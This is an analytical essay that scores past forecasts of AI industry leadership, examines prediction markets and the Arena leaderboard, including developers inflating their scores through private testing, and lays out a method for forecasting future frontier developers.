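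By 2023 OpenAI was ahead, and forecasters were asking whether anyone could keep a lead. In early April a senior Google engineer, identified by Fortune (2023) as Luke Sernau, circulated an internal document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI would win. SemiAnalysis published the leaked text in May but said it disagreed (Patel and Ahmad, 2023, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*). A "moat" is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

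Sernau expected open-source developers to overtake both companies. Meta's LLaMA had leaked that March, and within weeks volunteers had turned it into chatbots and run it on laptops. Many used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and stores the changes in a much smaller set of numbers, so an adjustment costs about $100 and takes less than a day. Developers can also build each adjustment on earlier ones, so Sernau thought that many small, quick improvements would beat occasional expensive retraining. He wrote that open models were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He named Meta as the one clear winner, since volunteers were improving its model for free.

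The main forecast failed, as open-weight models were still well behind the leaders in late 2026. The strongest open-weight models came from well-funded Chinese companies that trained them from scratch, and Meta's best model was no longer open. Sernau also expected that people would not pay for a restricted model if a comparable free one existed, but by late 2026 customers were paying Anthropic billions of dollars a quarter.

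He was wrong partly because of how he measured quality. He cited a test in which, more than half the time, users either preferred Koala, a $100 model, to ChatGPT or had no preference. On ordinary questions, a small model that has learned to imitate ChatGPT's style can look almost as good. Four months later, Patel and Nishball (2023) complained in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that tests of this kind rewarded style over accuracy or usefulness.

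Sernau was closer to the truth about the leaders' advantages over each other, which have not lasted. He pointed out that Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score, and the highest score passed from OpenAI to Google, back to OpenAI and on to Anthropic between August 2025 and June 2026. But the same three companies that led in 2023 were still leading in late 2026, so as a group they have so far kept their advantage over everybody else.

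At an event in India in June 2023, an investor asked OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, whether three very good engineers with $10 million could build something substantial. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," but that it was their job to try anyway. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models that other products build on. People mocked this answer in January 2025, when DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million to train a model nearly as good as OpenAI's (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'*, 2025).

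Altman's forecast that a team with $10 million would be hopeless has held up, since no team with that budget has trained a frontier model. DeepSeek had far more to spend, and the $5.6 million figure covered only a final training run. Some people repeated his remark as a claim that small challengers in general were hopeless. That broader forecast has done worse, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all reached the wider frontier with a fraction of OpenAI's budget.

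In August 2023 Patel and Nishball forecast that Google's computing power would return it to the lead. They expected Google's training compute to reach five times GPT-4's by the end of the year and saw a clear path to twenty times by the end of 2024. Business Insider's *AI bros are at war over declarations* (2023) summarized their argument as Google winning AI because it had the most top-flight chips. Patel and Nishball qualified the forecast by leaving open whether Google would dare to release its best models uncensored and at the expense of its existing business.

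Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, cost about 2.4 times as much to train as GPT-4 by Stanford's estimates, but it didn't give Google a clear lead. Google first took Epoch AI's record on November 18, 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro, and held it for 23 days. It also led the Intelligence Index for part of November 2026. So the compute did help, but only briefly and two years later than Patel and Nishball's tone suggested.

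The earlier forecasts were based on the chips Google would own rather than the chips its researchers would get to use. By August 2026 SemiAnalysis itself was making this point, and estimated that more than 20% of the AI chips Google would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 were going directly to Anthropic. But it overcorrected, putting Google's odds of leading again at zero and predicting that Meta and SpaceXAI would probably both have better models than Google by the end of 2026. In mid-November Google ranked third, ahead of both.

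The most accurate part of the 2023 article was a list given in passing. Patel and Nishball named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta as the companies whose researchers would have the most compute each. If X is counted as Musk's AI company, the list had 50% precision and 100% recall for the top three, and 83% precision and 56% recall for the wider frontier. It was far more accurate than Lee's or Webb's list, but it covered only three years, and the leaders already existed when it was written. A persistence forecast from mid-2023 would have named only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which would have been a perfect score on the top three.

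Patel and Nishball also described Hugging Face, Databricks and Together as having too few chips to compete, and none of the three has built a frontier model. Their forecast that European start-ups would fall behind for the same reason has held up too.

### When China would take the lead

In July 2017, The Economist argued that China might match or beat America in AI, partly because of its data (summarized in Garcìa Veiga, 2017, *The algorithm kingdom*). China had 730 million internet users, and people there paid for nearly everything by phone and seemed less worried than Westerners about sharing personal information. It also had plenty of capital and strong mathematicians. But The Economist cautioned that simulated data and better algorithms could make large data collections less valuable.

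That same month, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, summarized the plan at a conference in November, saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) reported the dates as his own prediction, and people still quote them that way. The transcript, in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was describing China's intentions.

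Schmidt gave a milder forecast when an audience member asked for his own. He assumed that America would keep its lead for five years while China caught up quickly, so the two might be about level by late 2022. He doubted that China could pass the United States by then. It didn't, and catching up took longer than he thought. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, China had no equivalent. A Chinese model first matched a leading American one in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%.

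In September 2018, *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) reported Lee's bolder forecast that China would overtake the United States within a decade. Lee argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. He thought the important ideas were already in place, and that the advantage would go to the country with the most data and the most engineers to apply them.

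McAfee, who had been chief economist at Yahoo and Microsoft, objected at the time that if the Chinese market was as unusual as Lee claimed, data about Chinese customers would be nearly useless for serving anyone else. He added that most of the payment data belonged to Tencent and Alibaba's payments affiliate, so it gave other companies no advantage, and that Visa's records were similar in scale to those of Tencent's WeChat Pay. He also thought Lee was too optimistic about the technology, particularly self-driving cars. These criticisms have aged well, but they didn't address Lee's largest error, which was to think that discovery was over in 2018, shortly before developers learned the effects of making language models a thousand times larger.

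In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (Belfer Center, 2020), Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt warned that China was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within ten years. Their evidence was mostly about applications. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a face-recognition contest, and people in China spent $50 through their phones for every dollar Americans did. But Allison and Schmidt thought China would have the advantage if progress came from implementation, and the United States would if it came from breakthroughs. So far it has come from breakthroughs. They also expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced chips, and chips have turned out to matter more than payment data.

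In March 2018, Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* reported that several experts, contrary to the prevailing view, expected China to come close without fully catching up. This is a good description of late 2026. They mainly argued that American and Canadian researchers were free to abandon a whole approach and start again, as some had recently decided to do. That reason is doubtful, because developers mostly built today's models by enlarging the existing approach.

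How close China is to the lead in AI depends on the measure. *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, from State of AI, which publishes a yearly review of the field, cites Stanford's finding that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, where people vote between answers, but none had taken and held first place. On the Intelligence Index, which relies more on private tests and long tasks, the best Chinese open-weight model was still 12 points behind in October. American developers set all eight records on Epoch AI's score between August 2025 and June 2026.

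The 2025 date in Schmidt's summary has passed without China taking the lead. Lee's forecast runs until 2028 and the Chinese government's plan until 2030, so neither has failed yet. None of the 2017 and 2018 forecasters allowed for the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022. Without those restrictions, China might have been closer to the lead, but its companies' data would not have mattered more.

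### Where the errors came from

The table sorts the twelve forecasts by the main reason each went wrong, if it did. Where a forecast had two weaknesses, the table gives the more damaging one.

| Forecast | Date for judging it | Result by late 2026 | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, July 2017: data may let China lead | None given | China close behind | Wrong resource |
| Schmidt, November 2017: rough parity with China in five years | November 2022 | Parity on some tests from 2025 | Timing |
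| The Economist, December 2017: Google leads | None given | In the top three, sometimes first | Held up in part |
| The Economist, December 2017: AI suits incumbents | None given | One incumbent among three leaders | Wrong resource |
| Experts cited by Axios, March 2018: China comes close but doesn't catch up | None given | Right so far | None |
| Lee, September 2018: seven companies dominate, and China leads | 2028 for China | One of the seven leads; China close behind | Missing firms |
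| Musk, December 2018: no chance for OpenAI without dramatic change | None given | The change came, so not scored | Timing, for the billions |
| Webb, March 2019: nine companies shape AI | About 2069 | One of the nine leads | Missing firms |
| Altman, October 2020: OpenAI needs many billions | None given | It got them and led | Timing, slightly |
| Sernau, April 2023: open source overtakes Google and OpenAI | None given | Open models still behind | Wrong measure |
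| Altman, June 2023: a $10 million team is hopeless | None given | Right so far | None |
| Patel and Nishball, August 2023: Google's compute wins | End of 2024 for compute | Google led briefly, from late 2025 | Wrong resource |

Some forecasts ranked companies or countries accurately, but by something that turned out not to decide the outcome. The Economist and Lee relied on private data. Patel and Nishball chose a better resource, but measured how much of it Google owned. Such errors are hard to spot beforehand because the resource had usually mattered in the previous round, as private data had in image recognition.

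No forecaster in 2018 could have listed Anthropic as a future AI leader, because its founders still worked at OpenAI or elsewhere. Lee and Webb could have named OpenAI, which was three years old, had famous backers and had already beaten a top professional at a video game. But they chose companies for their customers, data and cloud computing, and OpenAI had no product to sell. They left it out partly because they judged companies by the wrong resources.

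Some forecasts used the wrong measure of leadership. Sernau judged models by which answers people liked, and Allison and Schmidt judged countries by payments and face recognition. Lee's forecast has the same problem if readers take it as a forecast about the best model, which he didn't intend. A forecaster mainly interested in how widely people use AI can be right about that and still seem to have failed.

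Schmidt, Musk and Altman each predicted something that happened later than they expected. Schmidt predicted that China would catch up, and Musk and Altman predicted the need for billions of dollars. Such timing errors are the least embarrassing, but they can do the most harm to anyone who acts on the forecast. Musk left OpenAI's board partly because he didn't believe it could raise enough money in time, and he founded a competitor five years later.

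The forecasts that held up best were about what a competitor needs or who couldn't compete. They include Altman's remark about $10 million teams, the experts' doubts about China, and Patel and Nishball's list of companies without enough chips. These forecasts deserve some credit, but less than a correct forecast of the winner would, because most challengers fail and predicting that any one of them will fail is usually right. Altman also had an interest in discouraging competitors. Sutskever's 2017 argument about the size of experiments deserves more credit because it went against the experience of a field in which small laboratories had often beaten large ones, and he gave a reason that others could check.

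## How prediction markets did at naming the leading AI model

Most of the experts named a company or a country but left out the probability, the date or both. Prediction markets provide both, because traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens by a set date and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 74 cents therefore implies a chance of roughly 74%. Two of the largest such sites, Polymarket and Kalshi, run monthly and yearly markets on who has the best AI model.

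### Contracts and settlement

Polymarket's monthly contracts name companies, while most of Kalshi's name a single model, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). A Polymarket bet on Google wins if any Google model comes first, but a Kalshi bet on Gemini 4 Carbon loses if a different Google model does. In July, September and October 2026, the winning model wasn't on Kalshi's list, so every contract paid nothing.

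Kalshi and Polymarket both settle their markets using the text leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by public vote. They check it on the last day of the month, Kalshi at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon. If two companies tie on both rank and score, Polymarket gives the win to the one whose name comes first alphabetically. Polymarket's January 2026 market went by Arena's score, but by June it used the company's rank and turned to the score only to break ties.

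### What the leaderboard measures

Researchers at Berkeley opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later renamed it LMArena, and now call it Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

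1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

On November 24, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 1,523. By the formula, voters would choose Carbon over Neon about 52% of the time. The first-place model can therefore be only slightly better than those ranked just below it.

Arena's visitors ask questions they actually have, with new ones every day, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers. But voters reward answers they like, and they can't easily check a long proof or a large program. Arena can adjust its scores for style, such as an answer's length and formatting, but both markets use the table without that adjustment.

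The results can differ a lot from those of harder tests. The "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.6, which reasons before it answers, won Kalshi's June contract. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by June at least eight available or recently released models scored higher on Epoch AI's capability index, including three from Anthropic. Opus 4.6 scored about 156, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 161. The margins of error overlap, so the order isn't certain, but traders were betting on something different from what most people mean by the best model.

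Developers can also improve their Arena scores without improving their models much. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

Submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best score helps because every score includes some luck, and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other developers' models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In their simulations, choosing the best of 10 or 20 versions added between 50 and 100 points.

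Arena also passes data to developers, because a model's owner sees the questions that visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. They also trained a model on a mix of examples and varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on an Arena-like test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for its other abilities. This small data flywheel mainly benefits OpenAI and Google, the incumbent that many forecasters expected to lead, so Google's record on Arena may overstate its models' general ability.

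Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their experiments are easy to follow and the identical-copies test is hard to explain away. Meta's case also shows the limits of gaming the leaderboard, because Meta did not take first place even with 27 attempts. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena in April 2025, but Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, not the one it released.

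Arena has since tightened its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes came in, and removing votes from people with abnormal voting patterns.

### Who has held first place

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) ranked GPT-4 first in May 2023 with 1,274 points and Anthropic's Claude second with 1,224. GPT-4 stayed first until late March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it (Tom's Guide, *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*). Claude 3 Opus led by 1,253 to 1,251, which was within the margin of error (TechSpot, *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark*). OpenAI retook first place on April 11 with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo (Hi-Network, 2024).

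The lead then began to change faster. According to Singh and colleagues, Google took it on November 14, 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it on the 21st. Polyguana's *Will Anthropic have the top AI model on February 28?* shows that the market for the end of February 2025 settled in favor of Musk's company xAI. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from early April has Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,440 points. From August 2025 the table relies on DeFi Rate's list of settled markets, which can miss short leads between the monthly checks.

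| Period | In first place on Arena | Kind of firm |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to late March 2024 | OpenAI | Backed entrant |
| Late March to April 11, 2024 | Anthropic | Backed entrant |
| April 11 to November 14, 2024 | OpenAI, except for about two weeks in August when Google led | Backed entrant |
| November 14, 2024 to February 2025 | Google, except for one day | Incumbent |
| February to March 2025 | xAI, then xAI and OpenAI in turn | Entrant, backed entrant |
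| Late March 2025 to January 2026 | Google | Incumbent |
| February to September 2026 | Anthropic | Backed entrant |
| October to at least November 24, 2026 | Google | Incumbent |

Google looks stronger in this record than on other measures. Google led Arena at the end of every month from August 2025 to January 2026, but it held Epoch AI's record for only 23 days of that time. In the second half of November 2026, Google led Arena but was third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

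### How long a lead lasts

The record covers 42 month-ends from May 2023 to October 2026. Assuming the lead changed only on the recorded dates, OpenAI led at 17 month-ends, Google at 15, Anthropic at nine and xAI at one. That is enough to test whether predicting that the current leader will stay first works better than predicting that the richest incumbent will lead.

Testing the rule requires choosing a specific incumbent. Apple had the most cash in 2018 and Amazon planned the most capital spending in 2026, but neither has ever been first on Arena. The table uses Google, the choice most favorable to the rule, because it was the strongest firm in search, the business that chatbots threatened most.

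| Months ahead | Persistence forecast was right | "Google will lead" was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 of 41 (83%) | 15 of 41 (37%) |
| 3 | 28 of 39 (72%) | 15 of 39 (38%) |
| 6 | 20 of 36 (56%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| 12 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Persistence is much the better forecast a month or a quarter ahead, but it loses most of its value after a year. Its accuracy falls more slowly than you would expect from the monthly figure. If a leader had an 83% chance of keeping first place each month and could never regain it, it would lead six months later only about a third of the time. The actual share was 56%, because companies that lost first place sometimes regained it, as OpenAI did in April 2024 and Google did in March 2025.

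The incumbent rule's better result at twelve months is weak evidence. The 42 month-ends contain only eight separate periods of leadership, so the 30 twelve-month comparisons are far from independent. The rule was also wrong for the first 18 months, and all of its successes came after October 2024.

A company's lead also lasts longer than any one model's, because the company can release a successor before a rival overtakes it. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, but no later model has stayed there for much more than three months.

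### What traders added

*Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025) reported that Polymarket's prices in late December 2025 gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic won both markets. Arena added Claude Opus 4.6 to its text leaderboard on February 6, and the model's thinking version was Kalshi's winning model in both months.

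The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.55 for the March price and 0.42 for the June price. An even guess among four companies would have put 25% on Google and scored 0.06. A fully confident persistence forecast would have scored 1, as would a fully confident bet on the richest incumbent, because Google was both the leader and the richest incumbent.

The table adds three other sets of prices. Mousterou (2025) recorded the first. The second comes from *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*, a copy of Polymarket's page from January 12, 2026. The third, from about May 21, comes from Orrery's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*. In every case, the favorite was the company already in first place. The fourth column shows how often earlier leaders were still in first place after about the same length of time. It uses only data from months before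 the prices were recorded, so a trader could have calculated it at the time.

| Date of prices | For the end of | Favorite | Past leaders still in front | Winner | Score of the favorite's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2025 | January 2025 | Google, 83% | 84% | Google | 0.03 |
| About May 21, 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic, 75% | 76–83% | Anthropic | 0.06 |
| January 12, 2026 | March 2026 | Google, 79% | 76–80% | Anthropic | 0.62 |
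| Late December 2025 | March 2026 | Google, 74% | 76% | Anthropic | 0.55 |
| Late December 2025 | June 2026 | Google, 65% | 65% | Anthropic | 0.42 |

The prices are very close to the historical rates. Traders seem to have acted roughly as a careful persistence forecaster would, backing the current leader but giving it lower odds for more distant dates. With only five sets of prices, some of the match must be luck.

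The average score for the five is 0.34, worse than the 0.26 of an even guess. But the three bad scores all come from one event, the arrival of Opus 4.6, so they count as one mistake. A forecaster who had put 83% on the current leader at every month-end since 2023, looking one month ahead, would have averaged 0.14, against 0.48 for an even guess. Choosing the 83% from the whole record makes this comparison a little generous to the forecaster.

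Traders did better than simple persistence in a market's last few weeks, when they could see the leaderboard and knew which models were out. On June 15, 2026, CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) listed Anthropic at 90%, up from 75% in May. On November 24, Google was at 97% to win that month. These forecasts were good but of limited use, since anyone could have done nearly as well by looking up the current leader.

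The timing of a release can still make a late forecast wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon joined the text leaderboard on September 30, the day of the September check. That month's market settled in Anthropic's favor, and Google won the next month's.

### Forecasts for the end of the year

Markets that run for most of a year have a poor record so far, though there are few of them. In November 2024, Kalshi opened a market on which company would have the best model at the end of 2025, and traders broadly agreed on OpenAI. According to Kubinec, xAI rose to 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3. Google's price climbed slowly, then jumped above 91% after Gemini 3 came out in November, and Google won. At the start, the richest-incumbent rule would have beaten the traders. Traders also overreacted to DeepSeek's R1, when the price of a Chinese model reaching first place rose above 40%.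 By late December, that price was about 2%.

Manifold, where people bet play money, had a broader question, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*. In April 2025 the prices were 32% for OpenAI, 17% for Google, 14% for Anthropic and 10% for xAI. The question's creator decides the answer by personally judging the models people can use, so it could reasonably be Google, which led Arena on December 31, or OpenAI, which led Epoch AI's index. If the answer is Google, the April prices score 0.093 across all nine options (lower is better), barely better than the 0.099 for giving every option equal odds. If it is OpenAI, they score 0.060.

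In November 2023, when Microsoft hired Sam Altman after OpenAI's board had fired him, one trader commented under the question that Microsoft, an incumbent, was the obvious leader in the immediate future. Altman was back at OpenAI within days. The question's creator had also decided that Microsoft would get the credit if it bought OpenAI, so whether an incumbent wins can depend heavily on how a win is defined.

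In mid-June 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15% and OpenAI at 11%. By November 24, Google's models held the top three places on Arena, and Gemini 4 Carbon was the favorite in Kalshi's December market. If Google still leads on December 31, the June price for Anthropic will have a Brier score of 0.45. A persistence forecast made in June will also be wrong, while the richest-incumbent rule will be right.

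### Thin trading and inside information

Trading volume overstates how active these markets are. Polymarket's monthly markets from August 2025 to October 2026 had a combined volume of about $200 million, according to DeFi Rate. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* breaks down the $29 million traded on the January 2026 market. About half of it was on Meituan and Mistral, which had almost no chance of winning, while $1.7 million was on Google, which won. Much of the volume probably came from people betting against companies with almost no chance to earn a fraction of a cent per share.

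Trading is thinnest when a forecast would be most useful, well before the market closes. On January 12, when Google's price for the end of March was 79%, traders had exchanged only about $28,000 on that contract. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* reports 89 traders and about $10,000 of trading in the year-end market. A single person with a few thousand dollars could have moved these prices. The prices also aren't exact probabilities, since Kalshi's June prices for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, listed in Solflare's *Best AI in Jun 2026?*, add up to 104%.

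An analysis in Asterisk (2026) covered thousands of Polymarket and Kalshi contracts on subjects that might inform a decision. Among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate, but the analysis found no significant relationship in shorter ones. The author, who once built Google's internal prediction market, judged the markets on AI leadership too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation, partly because they settle on Arena's votes. The author now runs a company that sells AI forecasting, which competes with prediction markets, but the criticism of relying on Arena is consistent with the evidence from Singh and colleagues.

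The odds differ when a market settles on another test. Kalshi's market on the best coding model at the end of 2026 settles by scores on LiveBench, a set of tests with checkable answers. Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed Anthropic at 62% in June, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6%. Google was far behind OpenAI in this market, but ahead of it in the year-end market that used Arena. Arena's decisions about its own method also affect traders. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, gradually added older ones, and warned that scores might shift slightly.

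Employees of AI companies know release dates before the public does, and a release can decide one of these markets. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total, according to The Information. Nobody has shown that the bettors worked at OpenAI, and Kubinec doubted that an employee would risk a job there for a few thousand dollars. Kalshi bans trading on non-public information.

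Insider bets would make the prices more accurate but be unfair to everyone else. There is little sign of insider betting in the market that mattered most here. On January 12, 2026, Anthropic's contract for the end of March cost less than 4 cents, and 24 days later Anthropic released the winning model, Opus 4.6. Anyone who knew that the model was coming, and how good it was, could have received more than 25 times what they paid.

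## How to forecast the next frontier developers

Traders mostly backed whoever was already in front, which works for forecasts a month or two ahead, but the lead will probably change hands several times before the end of 2027 or 2031. A reasonable procedure is to define the question, reserve some probability for newcomers, estimate how quickly a lead fades, adjust for resources and organization, and then consider what could break the historical pattern.

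### Settling the question

A forecasting question about who will lead has to name its measure, because different tests can have different leaders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's capability index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering tests alone, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

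The example here is a forecast of which developer will be first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on December 31, using whichever version is current and counting only publicly available models. The candidates are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, a group of other established developers (Meta, SpaceXAI, Amazon and the leading Chinese companies), and a group of firms that are small or don't yet exist.

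The question also needs a rule for mergers. The Manifold question *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* has a sensible one, under which Anthropic would still win if Meta bought it, as long as Anthropic led the research.

### Room for newcomers

OpenAI was about seven years old when GPT-4 put it first on Epoch AI's index in March 2023. Anthropic took about three years to reach first place on that index, and xAI led on Arena less than two years after its founding. A company founded in December 2026 would have about a year to take the lead by the end of 2027.

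Small companies that already exist have a slightly better chance than companies not yet founded. Thinking Machines Lab opened in early 2025, and in July 2026 its best model scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, a level the leaders had reached nine months earlier. Allowing a 3% chance for all newcomers combined seems enough for 2027.

The allowance for a leader that is small today should be much larger in a forecast for 2031. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic led the Intelligence Index in early December 2026. In three of these four cases, the leader had been a small organization five years earlier. The exception is OpenAI in 2020, which had already published GPT-3.

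Three in four would be far too high as a forecast. The four cases overlap and all come from the early years of one technology, when competing cost far less. It is easier to split the problem in two:

- Suppose there is a 20% chance that something replaces language models by 2031, and a 40% chance that a newcomer leads if it does. Newcomers led between a quarter and a half of past transitions. This adds 8%.
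- Suppose there is an 8% chance that a newcomer leads if language models remain the core technology. This adds about 6%.

The total is roughly 15%. The inputs are guesses, and a forecaster who expects a new technology sooner should raise the figure.

### How fast a lead fades

The simplest useful model puts a firm in one of two states, leading or not leading. A leader loses first place in any month with probability *a*, and a firm that isn't leading takes it with probability *b*. If *p* is the chance that the firm leads this month, then

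next month's chance = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

In the long run the chance settles at *s* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), wherever the firm started. The distance from *s* shrinks by the factor (1 − *a* − *b*) each month, so the chance that today's leader is in front after *t* months is

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a* − *b*)^*t*

With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.07, the long-run share is 26%. A current leader's advantage over that share is multiplied by 0.73 each month, so half of it is gone in a little over two months. After a year about 2% of it is left, and the leader has about a 28% chance of still being in the lead.

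Those values of *a* and *b* are round numbers. The table gives new estimates from month-end leaders, using the Arena record and the dated scores that Epoch AI published for March 2023 to August 2026.

| Record | *a* | *b* | Long-run share | Chance of leading a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 0.20 | 0.07 | 26% | 28% |
| Arena, former leaders | 0.17 (7 of 41) | 0.05 (4 of 74) | 24% | 28% |
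| Epoch AI, former leaders | 0.22 (9 of 41) | 0.15 (7 of 47) | 40% | 41% |
| Epoch AI, all three leaders from the start | 0.22 (9 of 41) | 0.11 (9 of 82) | 33% | 34% |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI only | 0.16 (5 of 32) | 0.44 (4 of 9) | 74% | 74% |

The 40% in the third row can't be right for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once, because their shares would total 120%. It is too high because it omits the months before Anthropic and Google first led, when both were trying and failing to. Counting those months gives each firm a third, as expected for three equal contenders. The round numbers are close to what four equal contenders would produce.

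How well incumbency predicts the next leader can depend a lot on the firm, as OpenAI's row shows. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index at 32 of 42 month-ends. Anthropic and Google took the lead from it five times, and OpenAI regained it the first four times, after 16 to 84 days. OpenAI led in 24 months that can be compared with a year later, and it was also leading a year after 16 of them. Anthropic or Google led in six such months, and in no case was the same firm leading a year later.

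A forecaster working in 2025 would have been right to favor OpenAI heavily. By October 2026 the case was weaker, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the same index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The record is also unreliable because leads can be small. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June by less than one point, and Epoch AI has published two different scores, 164 and 166, for its successor, Fable 5.1.

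Under this model, Anthropic's present lead adds less than one percentage point to its chance of leading at the end of 2027, so the worked example treats the three firms as equals. The forecast depends almost entirely on which firms are still in the group that takes turns leading.

The top three is more stable than first place, but it does change. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI and Anthropic were in the top three at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 and at the end of August 2026. Google was in the top three only at the ends of 2024 and 2025. Mistral, a French start-up less than a year old, was narrowly third at the end of 2023, and Moonshot was narrowly third at the end of August 2026.

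Only one of the 18 periods of leadership on the two records went to a developer outside the main three, when xAI led Arena in early 2025. The rule of succession, a correction for small samples, adds one to the successes and two to the trials, which gives 2 in 20, or 10%. Meta and Moonshot each reached third place on one of the indexes in the summer of 2026, so the example forecast for 2027 is slightly higher, at 12%.

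### Resources and organization

Money works best in a forecast as a minimum requirement. A candidate meets it if it can pay for billions of dollars of research compute a year, and its financial rank among those that meet it should change the forecast very little. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Amazon all meet it. Universities and most start-ups don't, which is why the allowance for newcomers in 2027 is so small.

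Amazon is the latest evidence that passing isn't enough to lead. On December 1, 2026, it released the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which was 175 days behind the public frontier according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

Revenue growth may be a better predictor than cash. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold, and pointed out that revenue pays for more compute. Faster growth favors Anthropic while it lasts, but tenfold growth can't continue for many years.

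To assess incentives and organization, a forecaster can ask whether a new model would hurt the company's existing business and whether its researchers get the computers they need. Google's fear of harming search has mostly passed, but competition for its chips and the departures of 2026 still lower its chances. In the example, Google therefore loses five points for 2027, which are divided between Anthropic and OpenAI. For 2031, Google gains two points because it could survive a funding crisis better than those two companies, which have huge purchase commitments.

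### Whether AI-run research will make leads last

The evidence that leaders get overtaken comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems now do a large share of it, the developer with the best model may improve faster than everyone else and extend its lead.

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change,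 and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

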